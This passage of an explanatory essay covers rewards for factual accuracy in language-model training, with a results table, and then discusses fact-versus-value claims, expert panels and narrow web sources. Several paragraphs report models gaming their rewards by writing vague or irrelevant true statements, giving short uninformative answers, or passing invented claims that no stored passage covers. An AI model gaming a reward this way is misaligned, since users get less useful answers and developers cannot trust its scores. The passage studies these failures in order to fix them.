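A developer can also leave raters out of the factual part of training. Before training, Chen and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. A larger AI model then compared each new answer with the most relevant passages during training. The answer earned a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicted those passages and 0 otherwise. The table compares this reward with two others for the same 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to a standard set of answers, after adjusting for length.

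| Reward in training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Preferred by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| AI judge's overall score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Score based on supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| 1 if nothing is contradicted, otherwise 0 | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Training on an AI judge's overall score made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Rewarding the model for supported claims reduced errors, but the model also learned to write vague statements and true but irrelevant ones.

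The all-or-nothing reward did best. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so most of the removed claims were wrong. When the model was allowed to answer "I don't know," it did so for 55.2% of the questions in one short-answer test, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

This reward has loopholes too. An invented claim earns full marks if none of the stored passages mentions the subject. An answer that says almost nothing also earns full marks, and the model learned to give short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. Raters also mark refusals down heavily, so later training on their preferences might teach the model to go back to guessing.

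Checking is also slow. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that one popular method, which checks every claim separately, can take several minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues' method compares the whole answer with the passages at once and is two to four times as fast, but it still needed four copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. For models that reason step by step, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes checking both the final answer and each reasoning step against evidence. This gives the model more feedback but requires more checks.

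### Facts mixed with values

Many claims mix facts and values, so they can't simply go to one panel or the other. Whether it is "fine" to leave a chicken out at room temperature depends on how fast bacteria multiply, which is a factual question, and on how much risk someone will accept to save time. A fact-checker who marks the advice "it's fine to leave it out" as wrong is applying a standard of acceptable risk as well as knowledge of bacteria.

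Scoring rules can hide such decisions. Jain and colleagues let raters label a sentence "disputed", then counted that label as "inaccurate" when calculating accuracy. This is reasonable if a chatbot should avoid stating disputed claims as fact, but whether it should is a policy choice that no search can settle. A developer could keep "disputed" as a separate result and let a representative panel decide how the chatbot should handle those claims.

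The same split applies to the election example in Coyne's scheme. A public panel may have a legitimate say in whether a chatbot discusses who won an election, but it shouldn't get to vote on who won.

Judging tone can also take expertise. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* found that crowdworkers rated supportive messages more generously than trained experts did, and calls this "empathy inflation". The experts are better judges of whether a message follows the methods they were taught, but the person who receives it may be the best judge of whether it is comforting.

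Splitting ratings therefore leaves some hard cases, but it still helps with claims about facts such as a medication dose or a date, where a majority's preference is not evidence against a reliable source.

### Narrow experts, narrow sources

Relying on experts gives a narrow group a lot of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher David Estlund's similar objection to government by experts. Some people may well be more competent than others, but nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out can object to being ruled by those chosen.

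The objection is weaker if experts decide only questions of fact and have to show their evidence. A developer can also test candidates on claims with known answers instead of relying on degrees, as the improvement among Jain and colleagues' Prolific raters suggests. It can recruit experts trained in different countries and traditions, who are less likely to share blind spots. For questions about harm, Coyne points out that the people affected may notice dangers that outsiders miss, which makes their experience a kind of expertise.

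Sources can be narrow too. If every checker searches the same English-language pages, the whole panel will repeat any mistake in them, even if its members have different backgrounds. Findeis and colleagues' tool relies on an AI model to judge the search results and doesn't separately verify what the pages say. Chen and colleagues dropped every prompt for which they found fewer than three usable pages. This makes the checks more reliable, but it probably removes many questions about places and customs that few websites cover.

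An English search about how to ask politely for a second helping in Egypt might mostly find advice for tourists. An Egyptian checker could correct it from experience, but a strict sourcing rule would exclude the correction if the checker had no web page to cite. Local sources and native-speaking checkers would help, as would marking claims that lack evidence as "unknown" instead of "false".

Developers could measure this bias by having two teams check the same claims, one using English-language sources and the other using local ones. Where the verdicts differ, a third person should examine the sources, because a combined vote would favour the larger team.
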